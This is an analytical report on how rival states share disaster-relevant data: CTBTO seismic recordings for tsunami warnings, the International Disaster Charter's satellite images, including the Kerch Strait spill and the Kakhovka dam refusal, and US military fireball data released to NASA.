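The member states at first agreed only to tests and further study. Their decision, which CTBTO (2005) published in full, told the secretariat to work with national authorities and UNESCO-recognised international warning organisations to find out which data would be useful. Once those organisations asked for data, the secretariat could run technical tests with recordings from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, add auxiliary stations on request, and pass on the results of its automatic analysis. It also had to examine the legal position, the cost and the confidentiality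 of the data, and propose ways of helping developing countries set up national data centres. The member states would judge the tests at the end of the summer.

The long dispute over confidentiality ended more easily than seemed likely a year earlier. China and Israel, which had taken the strictest view of who could see the data, did not oppose the release. In return, the signatories insisted that the decision clearly define the recipients and that they use the data only for humanitarian purposes. Because UNESCO was responsible for recognizing recipients, the CTBTO did not have to judge each applicant itself. It probably also helped that the release exposed almost nothing new, since the first recipients were in Japan and the United States, whose governments already had the right to every recording.

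Some governments feared the CTBTO would turn into a disaster agency, so the decision said that the tsunami work "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system. The clause set no limit on money or staff, so those governments could cite it later but gained little else from it. Still, the main work did not visibly suffer. The CTBTO certified 37 more stations in 2005, according to its *Annual Report 2005*.

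The legal objection was harder to answer, because a warning centre needs data around the clock and the secretariat was still meant to be only testing the system. The member states responded by calling the new supply a test and having the secretariat make provisional arrangements with each recipient. But in September 2006 their working group on verification recommended a long-term supply of continuous, real-time data (CTBTO, 2006). The supply has now run for two decades under a treaty that is still not in force. The governments that expected it to last were right, though it is hard to find anyone it has harmed.

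A confidential paper from the secretariat put the minimum cost of supplying raw data from some stations at $250,000 a year, the Arms Control Association reported. That was about a quarter of one percent of the CTBTO's budget. Most of it would pay for software changes in Vienna, and the estimate left out extra staff and hardware. Some hoped that an international fund for the new Indian Ocean warning centre would cover part of the cost. Meanwhile, the Bush administration had asked Congress for about $4 million less than the United States owed the CTBTO for the coming year, a shortfall about sixteen times the minimum cost of the tsunami service.

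Brazil and Argentina objected for a different reason. They argued that if the CTBTO began to supply data round the clock, the United States would have everything it wanted from the treaty and no reason to ratify it. The US Senate had voted against ratification in 1999, and the Bush administration did not support the treaty. Yet the United States was one of the largest users of the network, which gave it readings that its own intelligence network could not. In effect, Brazil and Argentina were asking their partners not to give away a benefit they could withhold. Most of the other signatories were unmoved. One Western diplomat called it "the wrong issue to play politics with".

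Apart from the question of taste, the argument came too late. The United States already received all the raw data as a signatory, and the tsunami arrangement only added direct delivery to a warning centre. Governments had decided that signing was enough to receive the data, so ratifying gave no further access. Like the United States, Indonesia had signed without ratifying, and the treaty needed its ratification to enter into force. UNESCO approved a tsunami arrangement for Indonesia in June 2008, according to CTBTO (2008), when its parliament had still not acted. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but access to the data cannot have been the reason, because it already had that access.

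### From tremor to alert

Yamamoto had helped build the network while working for the CTBTO from 1997 to 2002, before moving to the Japanese agency that would use it. He was not a neutral judge, but his reasons for wanting the data were practical. Other seismic networks were dense in some regions and sparse in others, and they sent their recordings over the internet, which could fail. The test ban stations were spread more evenly and used a dedicated communication system. They also had broadband seismometers, which record slow vibrations as well as fast ones. Instruments that record only fast vibrations underestimate giant earthquakes, which release much of their energy in slow waves.

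A warning now develops roughly as follows.

1. The fault slips. The fastest waves, called P waves, travel about eight kilometres a second through the rock below the crust, so a station 1,000 kilometres away records them after about two minutes.
2. The station sends its recording to Vienna, where computers forward it to the warning centres automatically, without waiting for the IDC's analysis. In 2015 the average delay between station and warning centre was 30 seconds, according to CTBTO (2015).
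3. The warning centre's scientists combine the arrival times from several stations to locate the earthquake.
4. They estimate its magnitude from the P waves alone. This takes less than ten minutes. It is not very accurate, and tends to come out low for the largest earthquakes.
5. They compare the estimate with fixed thresholds and send a first message. In the Pacific, the Hawaii centre used to issue a regional warning from magnitude 7.6 and a wider, expanding one from 7.9. It now sends a threat message from 7.1.
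6. After 20 to 30 minutes, a slower method gives a much better magnitude and shows which way the fault moved. The scientists feed both into a computer simulation, which forecasts the waves at each coast.
7. Sea-level gauges show whether a tsunami is actually crossing the ocean, and the centre extends its warning or cancels it. Each country's own authorities decide whether to evacuate.

Because the thresholds are low, the first message is often a false alarm. In April 2012 a magnitude 8.6 earthquake struck off Sumatra, near the site of the 2004 disaster. The Hawaii centre issued an alert for the whole Indian Ocean in under nine minutes. The slower method then showed that the fault had slid sideways, and the gauges recorded only small waves. The centre cancelled the alert after four hours and ten minutes. It waited that long partly because a magnitude 8.3 aftershock posed a new threat.

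The magnitude estimates in steps 4 and 6 require waveforms. In the early 1980s the Soviet bloc was willing to exchange only a few numbers per tremor, which would have helped a warning centre locate an earthquake but not estimate its size by these methods. Tsunami warning could therefore benefit from the network only because negotiators in the 1990s had already agreed to share waveforms, which reveal more.

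Other instruments in the network may eventually help too. Underwater microphones at Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, recorded the 2004 tsunami, though its frequency was far below the range they were designed to detect. The Japan Weather Association has looked into infrasound, because a tsunami moves the air above it, producing low-frequency sound that travels faster than the wave.

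### How much time the data saves

The first tests began on 7 June 2005, when Japan's centre started receiving a continuous supply of recordings. Three years later, five centres in Japan, Hawaii, Australia and Malaysia were receiving data from 30 stations. The delay in the early tests never exceeded 30 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Signs Tsunami Warning Agreement with CTBTO*, and the data arrived sooner than data from other networks. The centres told the CTBTO that the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and warn people faster, though the 2006 announcement of this included no figure for the improvement.

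Figures for the benefit came later, all from the CTBTO itself. In the CTBTO's *New tsunami arrangements*, Tibor Tóth, then its head, cited two to two and a half extra minutes of warning and said the network's communication links worked close to 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for other international arrangements. When a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile in February 2010, about 20 of the network's stations sent data to the Pacific centres. In a press release afterwards, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Contributes Data to Post-Earthquake Tsunami Warning*, the CTBTO claimed "up to three minutes lead time compared to other data", a figure it has used ever since.

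Gains of this size are plausible, because a warning centre cannot start work until the P waves reach enough stations, and a new station 1,000 kilometres closer to the earthquake records them about two minutes earlier. *Baseline Assessment of the Importance of Contributions from Regional Seismic Networks* (Sardina, Koyanagi and Weinstein, 2020) calculates how much sooner the Hawaii centre would detect an earthquake if it added stations from regional networks to the Global Seismic Network, an established worldwide set of stations. The gain exceeded three minutes for Hawaii, Alaska, South America, New Zealand and the arc of islands that includes Sumatra, among other places. It exceeded two minutes even on the American west coast, where the Global Seismic Network was already dense.

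But that calculation is about regional networks. It shows that more stations save minutes, but not how many of those minutes are due to the test ban stations. The Hawaii centre's improvement is also hard to attribute. It took more than an hour to issue a first bulletin in 1998, and a median of six minutes by 2015. The centre's staff credit a faster way of estimating magnitude, better computers and internet connections, a growing number of stations (more than 600 by 2016) and a greater willingness to send out a rough estimate early. They do not single out the CTBTO, whose stations made up a modest share of the total. Some of the CTBTO's recordings also reach warning centres by other routes, because many host countries publish data from their own stations.

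The best-known case is the Japanese earthquake of March 2011. According to CTBTO (2024), Japanese authorities confirmed that the network's data had helped them issue timely warnings, which let many people escape to higher ground. This confirmation carries some weight because it comes from a user of the data. It is hard to say how much faster the data made the warnings, since Japan has one of the densest seismic networks in the world and would have detected an earthquake off its own coast in seconds. The Hawaii centre took its first magnitude for the earthquake, 7.9, from the Japanese agency and sent out a warning less than nine minutes after the earthquake. The network's data probably help more in countries with few instruments of their own. In 2015, Christa von Hillebrandt-Andrade, who chaired UNESCO's warning system for the Caribbean, encouraged the region's national centres to add the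 CTBTO's data to what they got from local stations.

The three-minute figure seems credible as an upper figure but not as a typical one. Three minutes matter on coasts that a wave reaches in ten or twenty minutes. Where the wave takes hours to arrive, a successful evacuation depends much more on what the national authorities do with the message. A draft assessment on OceanExpert reports that after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025, the Hawaii centre sent its first message within ten minutes and 23 more over the following 26 hours.

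### Agreements with national centres

After the tests succeeded, the CTBTO began making formal agreements. Japan signed the first on 11 August 2008, and the Philippines and Australia followed. UNESCO and the CTBTO formalised their own cooperation in 2010. *Transmission of raw waveform data* (Roblin, 2015) reports that by the end of 2014 the CTBTO had arrangements with 15 centres in 14 countries, including Russia. The number of stations supplying them had grown from 30 in 2008 to about 100.

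Growth since then has been slower. Venezuela's signature in February 2024 brought the total to 21 centres in 20 countries (CTBTO, *Seismic shift*). Cuba signed on 16 September 2025 for what CTBTO called its national centre for seismological research. Peru signed on 5 December 2025, and its navy-run centre is the 23rd, in the 22nd country (CTBTO, 2025). About 165 stations now supply the data, and Cuba, Venezuela and the United States all draw on the same stations.

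All 22 countries have signed the treaty. The 2005 decision referred only to organisations that UNESCO recognised, which could in principle have included a centre in a country that had not signed. In practice, signatories designate the centres and UNESCO approves them. The agreements therefore do not give any country data it was not already entitled to. They add a direct feed from Vienna to the people who issue warnings. Previously, the recordings went to a national data centre that a government had set up to watch for nuclear tests.

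The nine states with nuclear weapons fall into three groups.

| States | Tsunami agreement | Right to the network's data as a signatory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Russia, France | Yes | Yes |
| China, Britain, Israel | No | Yes |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | No | No |

The United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, both take part. We can infer little from China's absence about its willingness to share, because its experts can already obtain every recording from Vienna and could pass on what a Chinese warning centre needed. The same is true of Britain and Israel. Of the nuclear-armed states, only India, Pakistan and North Korea lack this access, and even they can find many of the recordings in public archives, often with a delay.

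A signatory's rights are useful only if its government exercises them. At the end of 2005, 90 signatories, barely half of the total, had named an organisation to receive the network's data. The gap has persisted, and the CTBTO still has a programme called National Data Centres for All, which aims to ensure that every signatory can obtain and analyse the data (CTBTO, 2026).

### India's objection to sharing its own data

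India had reasons to stay out besides its objections to the treaty. In the same week as the Vienna decision, UNESCO hosted a meeting in Paris to plan a warning system for the Indian Ocean. According to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005), twenty countries offered support, all with conditions. Several wanted all members to distribute raw data freely and immediately. India, which had the most comprehensive plan for a warning centre, offered only "international product sharing", meaning the results of its own analysis. The final communiqué asked governments to "make every endeavor" to share data in or near real time.

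Indian officials did not want to broadcast a detailed record of a future nuclear test. According to Dawn, Indian seismologists raised another concern at a UN conference in December 2005, saying that others could use seismic data to map the seabed and learn about India's submarines and warships. India had by then agreed to share data on earthquakes above magnitude 6. G.D. Gupta, the head of seismology at its science ministry, argued that this was enough for tsunami warning because only earthquakes above magnitude 7 could cause a tsunami.

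The limit at magnitude 6 happens to protect a good deal. Using the yield formula from the 1980s, with a constant of about 4.45 for old, hard rock like that of Semipalatinsk, an explosion of magnitude 6 would have a yield of

10^((6 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 117 kilotons

India has never announced a test that large, and in softer rock a test would have to be larger still to reach magnitude 6. By sharing recordings only above that magnitude, India would have given its neighbours data on every earthquake likely to cause a tsunami, but none on the kind of test it might carry out. The Soviet Union had made a similar bargain in the 1970s and 1980s, though it shared a few numbers and held back the waveforms, while India shared full recordings of a few events.

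Some Indian scientists pointed out a drawback of the compromise. Rajendra Kumar Chadha, of the National Geophysical Research Institute in Hyderabad, wanted the stations in the Himalayas to send their data in real time to Delhi and the rest of the world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How India's nuclear secrecy hampers earthquake detection* (2005). Waiting to find out whether an earthquake is big enough before sharing its data loses some of the minutes that the effort was meant to save.

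### Fallout, ash and a lost submarine

Most observers in Vienna were partly wrong in 2005 when they doubted that the tsunami decision would lead to other civilian uses. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, the network's radionuclide stations detected the fallout, first in Japan and within about two weeks around the northern hemisphere. The readings helped governments establish which radioactive substances had escaped, how concentrated they were and where they were going. At ISODARCO, an Italian school on arms control, Tóth later showed daily maps of the detections alongside a model that uses wind data to trace how such a release spreads. The stations were doing almost exactly what they were designed to do, since a damaged reactor and a leaking test site both release radioactive particles and gases into the wind. At first the CTBTO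 sent the readings only to signatories, and the public learned of them through national institutes that published their own estimates.

The network could also help warn aircraft about volcanic ash, which can stop a jet engine. Its stations detect infrasound from distant eruptions, as they did in 2010 when Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland erupted and grounded much of Europe's air traffic. These detections could alert aviation authorities to an eruption in a remote place before a satellite or a pilot saw the plume. Experts had discussed this use before 2004, and the Arms Control Association still listed it among the network's potential uses when South Korea signed its tsunami agreement. The idea has led to nothing on the scale of the tsunami agreements, probably in part because infrasound shows that a volcano has erupted but cannot by itself show how much ash is in the air, or at what height.

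In November 2017 Argentina, one of the two governments that had urged caution about releasing the network's data twelve years earlier, lost the submarine San Juan in the South Atlantic with 44 people on board. The network's underwater microphones near Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, thousands of kilometres away, had recorded a short, unusual sound on 15 November, the day the crew last made contact. Analysts in Vienna placed its source near the submarine's last known position and passed the result to the Argentine authorities about a week later. The data came too late to save anyone, but it gave the families and the navy a rough time and place for the loss. A search company found the wreck a year later, at a depth of about 900 metres.

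The case also shows how much these instruments can reveal. Every signatory had access to the recordings, including several that operate submarines and try hard to hide them. A working submarine is far too quiet for such a sparse network to track, but a navy that loses one must now assume that its rivals may have recorded the moment.

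## From 2000: satellite images for disasters

The Disaster Charter is much easier for rivals to join than the test ban network because its space agencies choose every image they share. A state that hosts a seismic station for the test ban network cannot choose which tremors its rivals see.

The Charter grew out of UNISPACE III, a United Nations conference on outer space in July 1999 that called for a worldwide system to manage disasters. Many satellites could already photograph floods and landslides, but rescuers had no single place to request the images until the Charter provided one. Canada's space agency joined the founders, the European and French space agencies, in October 2000.

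The first request came within weeks, on 27 November, when Slovenia's civil protection service asked for images of a landslide. It had hit the village of Log pod Mangartom on the night of 16 November and killed seven people. Krištof Oštir, who had just finished a PhD, managed the project. He later told the International Charter Space and Major Disasters that he had no set procedure and that the images arrived by post on CDs. The European and Canadian agencies sent radar images, and the French agency sent ordinary photographs. Nobody could reach the site for a long time, so the maps he made from these images were crucial to the response.

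### How China and Russia joined

Any agency or company that operates satellites may apply, but the Charter requires the existing members to approve each newcomer unanimously. The two American members, the weather and ocean agency NOAA and the US Geological Survey (USGS), could therefore have kept out China's agency in 2007 and Russia's in 2013. India's agency, a member since 2001, could have done the same, but none of the three did.

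Under the Charter's *Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016), the admission process includes members visiting the applicant's site, training its staff and testing whether it can deliver images quickly. The visitors check that the applicant can do the work, and have no reason to look for anything it might be hiding.

Russia benefited from the Charter before it joined. According to UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that helps countries use satellite data in disasters, the USGS activated the Charter for Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, and the country's emergencies ministry during floods in August 2012, and managed the project itself. Roscosmos became the fifteenth member on 28 August 2013, at an international air and space show. Kolesnikov and Shumeiko (2013) announced this in *Roscosmos, the 15th Participant in the International Charter*. Both worked at the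 centre that processes Russia's satellite images, and both had come from the military, one from the General Staff and the other from the defence ministry's centre for technical information. Military experience is common in this field, and it did not stop Western agencies from working with them.

Members have few obligations under the Charter. It was signed by agencies rather than governments, so no parliament had to ratify it, unlike the test ban treaty. Cooperation is voluntary, and the members exchange no money. The agreement renews automatically every five years unless they decide to end it. It has no permanent headquarters. The lead rotates every six months, and the lead agency hosts the board and coordinates the work. The French agency led for the seventh time from October 2025 to April 2026.

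A member must sit on the board, keep a desk that takes orders for images, and provide someone to manage projects when its own country asks for help. According to USGS's *The international charter for space and major disasters* (2011), the manager's home agency pays the project's expenses. Members also promise to give the Charter's requests the highest priority, unless doing so would endanger a satellite. But they need not launch satellites for the Charter or spend more than they already do.

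### The Kerch Strait oil spill

On 15 December 2024 a storm in the Black Sea broke the Russian tanker Volgoneft-212 in two, near the strait that separates Russia from Crimea. One sailor died, and a second tanker ran aground nearby. Volgoneft-212 was carrying 4,300 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was by then almost three years into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

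Only an authorized user, usually a national body in charge of emergencies, may request images. It calls a confidential number and sends a form with the time, the coordinates, the type of hazard and a contact. A country without an authorized user can ask through another country's authorized user, the United Nations or, in Asia and the Pacific, a regional disaster centre. Russia's emergencies ministry, known as EMERCOM, made its request on 16 December.

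A duty operator, available around the clock, checks the caller's identity and the form. The request then goes to an emergency on-call officer, a job the member agencies take in turn. The officer works out which satellites can cover the area soonest and sends requests to the agencies that run them. Each agency's order desk programs its own satellite and may also search its archive for an older image, so that analysts can compare the area before and after the disaster.

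Radar was the obvious choice for the Kerch spill. An ordinary camera needs daylight and a clear sky, while a radar satellite sends out its own pulses, which pass through cloud. Oil smooths the small waves that would normally scatter a pulse back to the satellite, so a slick appears as a dark patch in the image.

The Charter's secretariat appoints a project manager to collect the images and pass them to analysts, who turn them into maps. In this case the manager was Andrey Kuklin of Roscosmos. The Charter's record of the activation lists analysts from Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, whose government tracks marine pollution by satellite through a service called ISTOP. The Charter's *Oil spill in Russia* (2024) lists sixteen maps, all made from Canadian or European radar images.

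| Date of image | Owner of satellite | Maps | Maker of maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 December | Canada, Europe | 2 | Roscosmos |
| 19 December | Canada, Europe | 2 | ISTOP |
| 20 and 21 December | Canada | 3 | ISTOP |
| 23 December | Europe | 1 | ISTOP |
| 26 and 31 December | Canada | 2 | ISTOP |
| 2 to 12 January | Europe | 6 | ISTOP (one map names no maker) |

While Canada was arming Ukraine, its government's analysts spent almost four weeks mapping oil for a Russian ministry. Canada also gave Russia an image, which Roscosmos used to make one of the first two maps.

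EMERCOM asked again on 6 February and 3 April 2025, more than seven and fifteen weeks after the spill respectively. UN-SPIDER puts the limit for requests at ten days after a disaster, but the members accepted both requests, and Canadian analysts worked on them. By then, according to the Charter's *Oil spill in Russian Federation* (2025), oil had reached beaches as far north as Berdyansk, a Ukrainian port under Russian occupation. The US State Department asked NOAA's oil spill specialists for help, according to NOAA's *Volgoneft 212 sinking and oil spill; Kerch Strait* (2024).

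### What an agency gives away

The Kerch Strait is militarily sensitive because Russia supplies its forces in Crimea partly over the bridge across it, which Ukraine has attacked more than once. A radar image good enough to map oil may also show the bridge and the ships around it. Yet Russia gave up almost no secrecy by asking for the images, because foreign satellites could already photograph the strait at any time. No state needs another's permission to photograph it from orbit, and the 1986 UN principles that the Charter cites did not change that.

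An agency that supplies images faces a different risk, because the images reveal how much detail its satellites can see and how fast it can redirect them. Each agency chooses which satellites to list and sets its own terms for the data, so spy satellites stay off the list. Roscosmos offers only satellites that carry cameras or weather instruments. Russia launched a civilian radar satellite, Kondor-FKA, in May 2023, but it is not on the Charter's list for 2024.

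Most of the satellites that do appear have capabilities that are already largely public. American commercial satellites, whose owners sell such images, supplied 16,269 of the 28,359 images delivered in 2024 (57 percent), according to the Charter's annual report. Europe puts the images from its Sentinel satellites online for anyone to download, so Russia could have had them without belonging to the Charter. Analysts used Sentinel images for nine of the sixteen Kerch maps and for a map of the April 2024 floods in Russia's Orenburg region.

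The text lets defence and security bodies request images on behalf of a country hit by a disaster. They must use the information only for the agreed purpose and report on how they used it, but nobody inspects them. A navy could keep a picture of a flooded foreign port, though it would seldom learn much that commercial images would not show.

Roscosmos could have withdrawn quietly by sending fewer images, but it did not. Its Kanopus-V satellites supplied 507 images in 2023, and in 2024 they and its Resurs-P satellites supplied 540, about 6 percent of that year's 8,386 optical images from outside the American commercial fleet. Satellites run by China's space agency and Chinese companies supplied about 1,000. These totals are a poor measure of generosity, since some of the images covered the suppliers' own disasters and one large image may be more useful than several small ones. But they show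 that both countries were still taking part in practice. Russia's delegation also told a UN space subcommittee in 2025 that Russian satellites provide data to other countries, above all for emergencies.

Help has also gone in the other direction. When the members searched for a missing Chinese fishing vessel in May 2023, American commercial satellites supplied 74 of the 160 images. The United States, Russia and China are among the six countries for which the members have activated the Charter most often. They have also activated it for Iran and North Korea.

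### Speed and coverage

The Charter has 17 members and draws on more than 270 satellites, many of them small commercial ones. Its thousandth activation came on 3 November 2025, after an earthquake in Afghanistan, according to the Charter's *1,000 activations for the International Charter* (2025). The Charter's *Strengthening Global Disaster Response* reports that the total had passed 1,100 by 2026. Annual activations rose from 11 in 2001 to 63 in 2023 and a record 85 in 2024.

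Part of this growth came after registration opened in September 2012. Until then, most authorized users were disaster agencies from member countries, and everyone else had to make requests through one of them or through the UN. By September 2025 there were 107 authorized users in 96 countries. Authorized users made 18 requests on behalf of other countries in 2007 and none in 2023, while requests for their own countries rose from 17 in 2012 to 41 in 2024.

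The Charter still covers only a small share of disasters. Its *Global Reach* compares its activations with an international database that recorded 393 natural disasters in 2024. Members responded to 9.6 percent of them, but to 17 of the 50 deadliest, which together caused more than half of all reported deaths. In 2023, too, more than half of the deadliest disasters went without Charter images. Satellites are poorly suited to some disasters, such as heatwaves, which leave little to map. The rules also exclude droughts because they develop slowly, and somebody usually has to request images before members provide them.

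European Union countries don't need to rely on the Charter, because the EU has its own emergency mapping service, Copernicus, which it activated 89 times in 2024. The Charter had only six activations in Europe that year, and four were for Russia. Russia therefore probably gets more out of the Charter than its western neighbours do. But like any member, it would lose little of that benefit by leaving, because its emergency ministry, EMERCOM, could still register as an authorized user.

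The published figures on speed come from the Charter itself, which reports that in 90 percent of the 2023 activations the first image taken after the disaster arrived within two hours. It does not say what the two hours are measured from. If they were measured from the request, the figure would be remarkable, because a satellite often takes many hours to pass over the right place. For the Kerch spill, the earliest image behind a published map dates from two days after the request. The Charter's anniversary article treats the time to the first useful map as something the members still need to shorten.

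A fast map may also go unused. Oštir, now a professor in Ljubljana, says that Slovenian rescuers rarely use even the EU's maps, because civil protection has no technical team of its own to interpret them. Members also do not use every image they deliver, so the large totals in the annual reports overstate how much reaches rescuers.

### Russia, Ukraine and the Kakhovka dam

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Space Agency broke off its joint Mars rover mission with Roscosmos but kept working with it through the Charter. The Charter's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 both list Roscosmos as an author, alongside the European, French and German space agencies and Europe's weather satellite organisation. Britain's space agency hosted the Charter's board in April 2023. Roscosmos did not hold the rotating lead between October 2022 and April 2025, but a wait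 that long is ordinary with 17 members.

The other members could not easily have expelled Russia, because the Charter has no procedure for expulsion. It allows an agency to leave and allows the members to end the Charter by mutual consent. But the other members could have refused Russian requests one at a time, or sent no images, since they promise only their best efforts. Canada's work at Kerch is good evidence that at least one of them chose to help.

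Ukraine has received much less. Only one activation is recorded for it from 2000 to 2024, and it came before 2023. The founding text defines a disaster as the result of a natural phenomenon or a technological accident. It never mentions war, but later documents state that the definition excludes armed conflict.

On 6 June 2023 the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine gave way while Russian forces held it. Ukraine accused Russia of blowing it up, and Russia blamed Ukraine. The Charter's *Annual Report 2023* accounts for all 68 requests that year. One of them, call 947, concerned a "non-natural flash flood caused by a dam break in the Russian Federation". The members decided the request fell outside the Charter's scope.

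The report doesn't name the dam or date the request. If the requests are listed in chronological order, this one came between a request for a flood in Ecuador on 5 June and another for a storm in India on 13 June, so it was very probably about Kakhovka. The wording suggests that a Russian authority made the request, since Moscow claims to have annexed the surrounding region. None of the other 67 requests concerned Ukraine.

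The Charter can cover dam failures. Three months later the members accepted a request for the Libyan city of Derna, where a storm had burst two dams. Accepting the Kakhovka request would have been much harder. An authorized user may ask directly only about its own country, so agreeing to a Russian request would have implied that the land was Russian. The Charter covers accidents, so the members, including Roscosmos, would also have had to treat the breach as one. Normally they never have to decide who caused a disaster, and no member has to fear that its images will help to prove it responsible. That is probably the main reason they share images so easily. The question of blame would be much harder to avoid if rivals reported AI incidents through a shared channel.

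The members have not applied the exclusion entirely consistently. In February 2024 they activated the Charter for an oil spill off Yemen. The annual report does not name the ship, but it was probably the Rubymar, a cargo vessel that a Houthi missile had hit ten days earlier. If so, the members were willing to map damage from an armed attack when no member's government was accused of it. One case does not establish a rule, and the members may simply have treated the spill as pollution, which the Charter covers.

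The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, which works on conflicts as well as natural disasters, mapped the Kakhovka flood despite the refusal. It used a commercial image taken at 08:07 UTC on the day of the breach. UNOSAT's *Damage assessment around the Nova Kakhovka Dam, Ukraine* (2023) counted 270 affected structures near the dam. Three days later UNOSAT estimated that the flood covered about 620 square kilometres and potentially affected about 110,000 people. Maps were of limited help to people on the Russian-held side. Later that month a senior UN relief official said that Russia had so far declined the UN's requests to help them, according to UN News' *Russia declines UN request for aid access to areas flooded by Ukraine dam breach* (2023).

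## From 2009: sharing data on dangerous asteroids

The Disaster Charter's members keep their spy satellites off its list, but the United States has released some data from military satellites for decades because those satellites are very good at recording meteors. American early-warning satellites are designed to detect missile launches, and sensors on them and on GPS satellites are designed to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. An asteroid a few metres wide that hits the air at 20 kilometres a second produces a similar flash, which astronomers call a fireball or bolide.

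Peter Brown, an astronomer at the University of Western Ontario, and his colleagues analysed almost 300 of these flashes, recorded over eight and a half years. According to Scientific American's *Satellites Track Near-Earth Asteroid Explosions*, they concluded that ten-megaton explosions happen only about a third as often as astronomers had believed. No other instruments could have supplied the data, because most fireballs explode over oceans or other remote places.

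The Air Force shared its fireball records informally for more than a decade, then stopped in early 2009. On 16 March, Brigadier General Robert Rego of Air Force Space Command sent a memo calling for a review of how the military protected fireball reports, which might reveal sensitive traits of its system for detecting nuclear explosions. David (2009), in *Military Seeks Common Ground with Scientists on Fireball Data Flap*, reported that the concern was mainly about light curves, which show how a fireball's brightness changes over time. Insiders said that one had been openly posted the year before, to the military's annoyance. A light curve helps scientists work out how strong an asteroid was and where it broke up. It may also help a rival work out how faint or brief a flash the sensors can detect, and so what kind of explosion they might miss.

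Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer at the Secure World Foundation, suggested that the Pentagon may have wanted to hide what its newer satellites could do, or may have lacked the expensive software needed to handle secret and public data together (Nextgov, *Pentagon Stops Sharing*, 2009, quoting the journal Nature).

Rego denied that the policy had changed. In July the Air Force promised to resume sharing, perhaps within a few months, according to a Nature brief that Baalke (2009) reposted in *US Air Force Will Continue to Share Fireball Data*. But talks were still going on in 2010, and the fireball list on the website of Brown's research group still ended with one over Africa on 7 October 2008. By then the military had decided which facts it would release about each event. In a Space.com interview, which Live Science republished as *U.S. Military in Talks to Share Fireball Data*, Rego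 listed the date, time, place, altitude, estimated speed, total light energy and a judgment on whether the object was an asteroid or a comet, but not light curves.

NASA and the Air Force signed a written agreement in January 2013, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began publishing the events online. Updates stopped again in early 2014, this time because of budget and staff cuts, until the two sides amended the agreement that June. In April 2022 the US Space Force, which had taken over the satellites, released decades of light curves, the records at issue in 2009. JPL's database then covered nearly 1,000 events going back to 1988, according to JPL's *US Space Force Releases Decades of Bolide Data to NASA* (2022).

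The data are still uneven in quality. *Decameter-sized Earth Impactors* (2026), which uses the light curves, finds that the energies generally agree with those from other instruments and the altitudes are usually right to within two or three kilometres, but the speeds and directions are less reliable. *Calibration of CNEOS Fireball Velocities and the Robustness of Nominally Hyperbolic Events* (Duran and Loeb, 2026) counts 1,069 events as of August 2026. Only 360 of them had a published speed and direction, and none of these came with a margin of error. In the nine best recent cases that the paper compares with independent measurements, the satellite speeds were on average one kilometre a second too low, and one direction was off by 16 degrees.

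*Near Earth stream decoherence revisited* (2024) attributes the errors to the data being intentionally degraded to hide military capabilities. That may be right, but the errors could also arise because the sensors were built to measure the timing and size of nuclear explosions, which, unlike meteors, have no direction of travel worth measuring.

The US government's fireball catalogue omits margins of error, which limits what scientists can conclude from it. Taken at face value, its data show that seven of the 354 fireballs with complete records were moving too fast to belong to the solar system. Abraham Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, has argued that one of them, from January 2014, came from another star. US Space Command confirmed the fireball's high speed, but its sensors had recorded less than five seconds of data, too little to settle the origin. Duran and Loeb now conclude that the catalogue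 can help identify events worth following up but cannot prove that any of them is interstellar, and they ask the government to publish its error estimates.

The United States gets no data in return for this release, and anyone can download it, including rival states. If the United States stopped releasing the data, nobody could exclude it from any benefit in response. The release has depended on relations between NASA and the military, and it was interrupted twice in five years without any dispute with another country.

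### Chelyabinsk

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded some 30 kilometres above the ground near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave shattered thousands of windows, and about 1,500 people were hurt, many by flying glass. It was the largest explosion of its kind since one flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, according to *Chelyabinsk airburst, damage assessment, meteorite recovery, and characterization* (2013). The asteroid came from roughly the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot look, and nobody saw it before it hit the atmosphere.

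In *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors*, Brown, Assink and colleagues compared measurements of the airburst's energy from four methods, in kilotons of TNT.

| Method | Best estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic waves | 430 | 220 to 630 |
| Infrasound | 600 | 350 to 990 |
| US government sensors | 530 | 450 to 640 |
| Video recordings | more than 470 | not given |

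The seismic figure comes from about 70 stations more than 4,000 kilometres away, which recorded the seismic waves produced when the shock wave struck the ground. The team converted the size of those waves into energy using records of past nuclear explosions in the air. The team also checked all 42 infrasound stations then in the International Monitoring System and found clear signals at 20. Larger explosions produce infrasound waves with longer periods, so the team calculated the energy from the average period at the 12 best stations.

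The satellite figure is easy to reproduce. The sensors measured 3.75 × 10¹⁴ joules of light, and researchers assume that about 17 percent of a fireball's energy comes out as light:

3.75 × 10¹⁴ / 0.17 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁵ joules ≈ 530 kilotons

The video estimate depends partly on the satellite data, because the team used the satellites' peak brightness to set its scale. The seismic and infrasound estimates don't use American satellite data, and both are consistent with the satellite figure. Any signatory of the test ban treaty, including Russia, could therefore check the American figure with recordings it already had. Staff of the International Data Centre in Vienna co-wrote the paper with scientists from American weapons and naval laboratories and the French atomic energy commission.

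The meteor also tested the CTBTO's equipment. The blast was the largest its infrasound stations had recorded, and the farthest station to detect it was 15,000 kilometres away in Antarctica (CTBTO, 2013). Analysts could tell it from a bomb or a mine blast because the source of the sound was moving. *The 2013 Russian fireball largest ever detected by CTBTO infrasound sensors* (Le Pichon, Ceranna and colleagues, 2013) reports waves that had travelled twice round the globe and estimates the energy at 460 kilotons.

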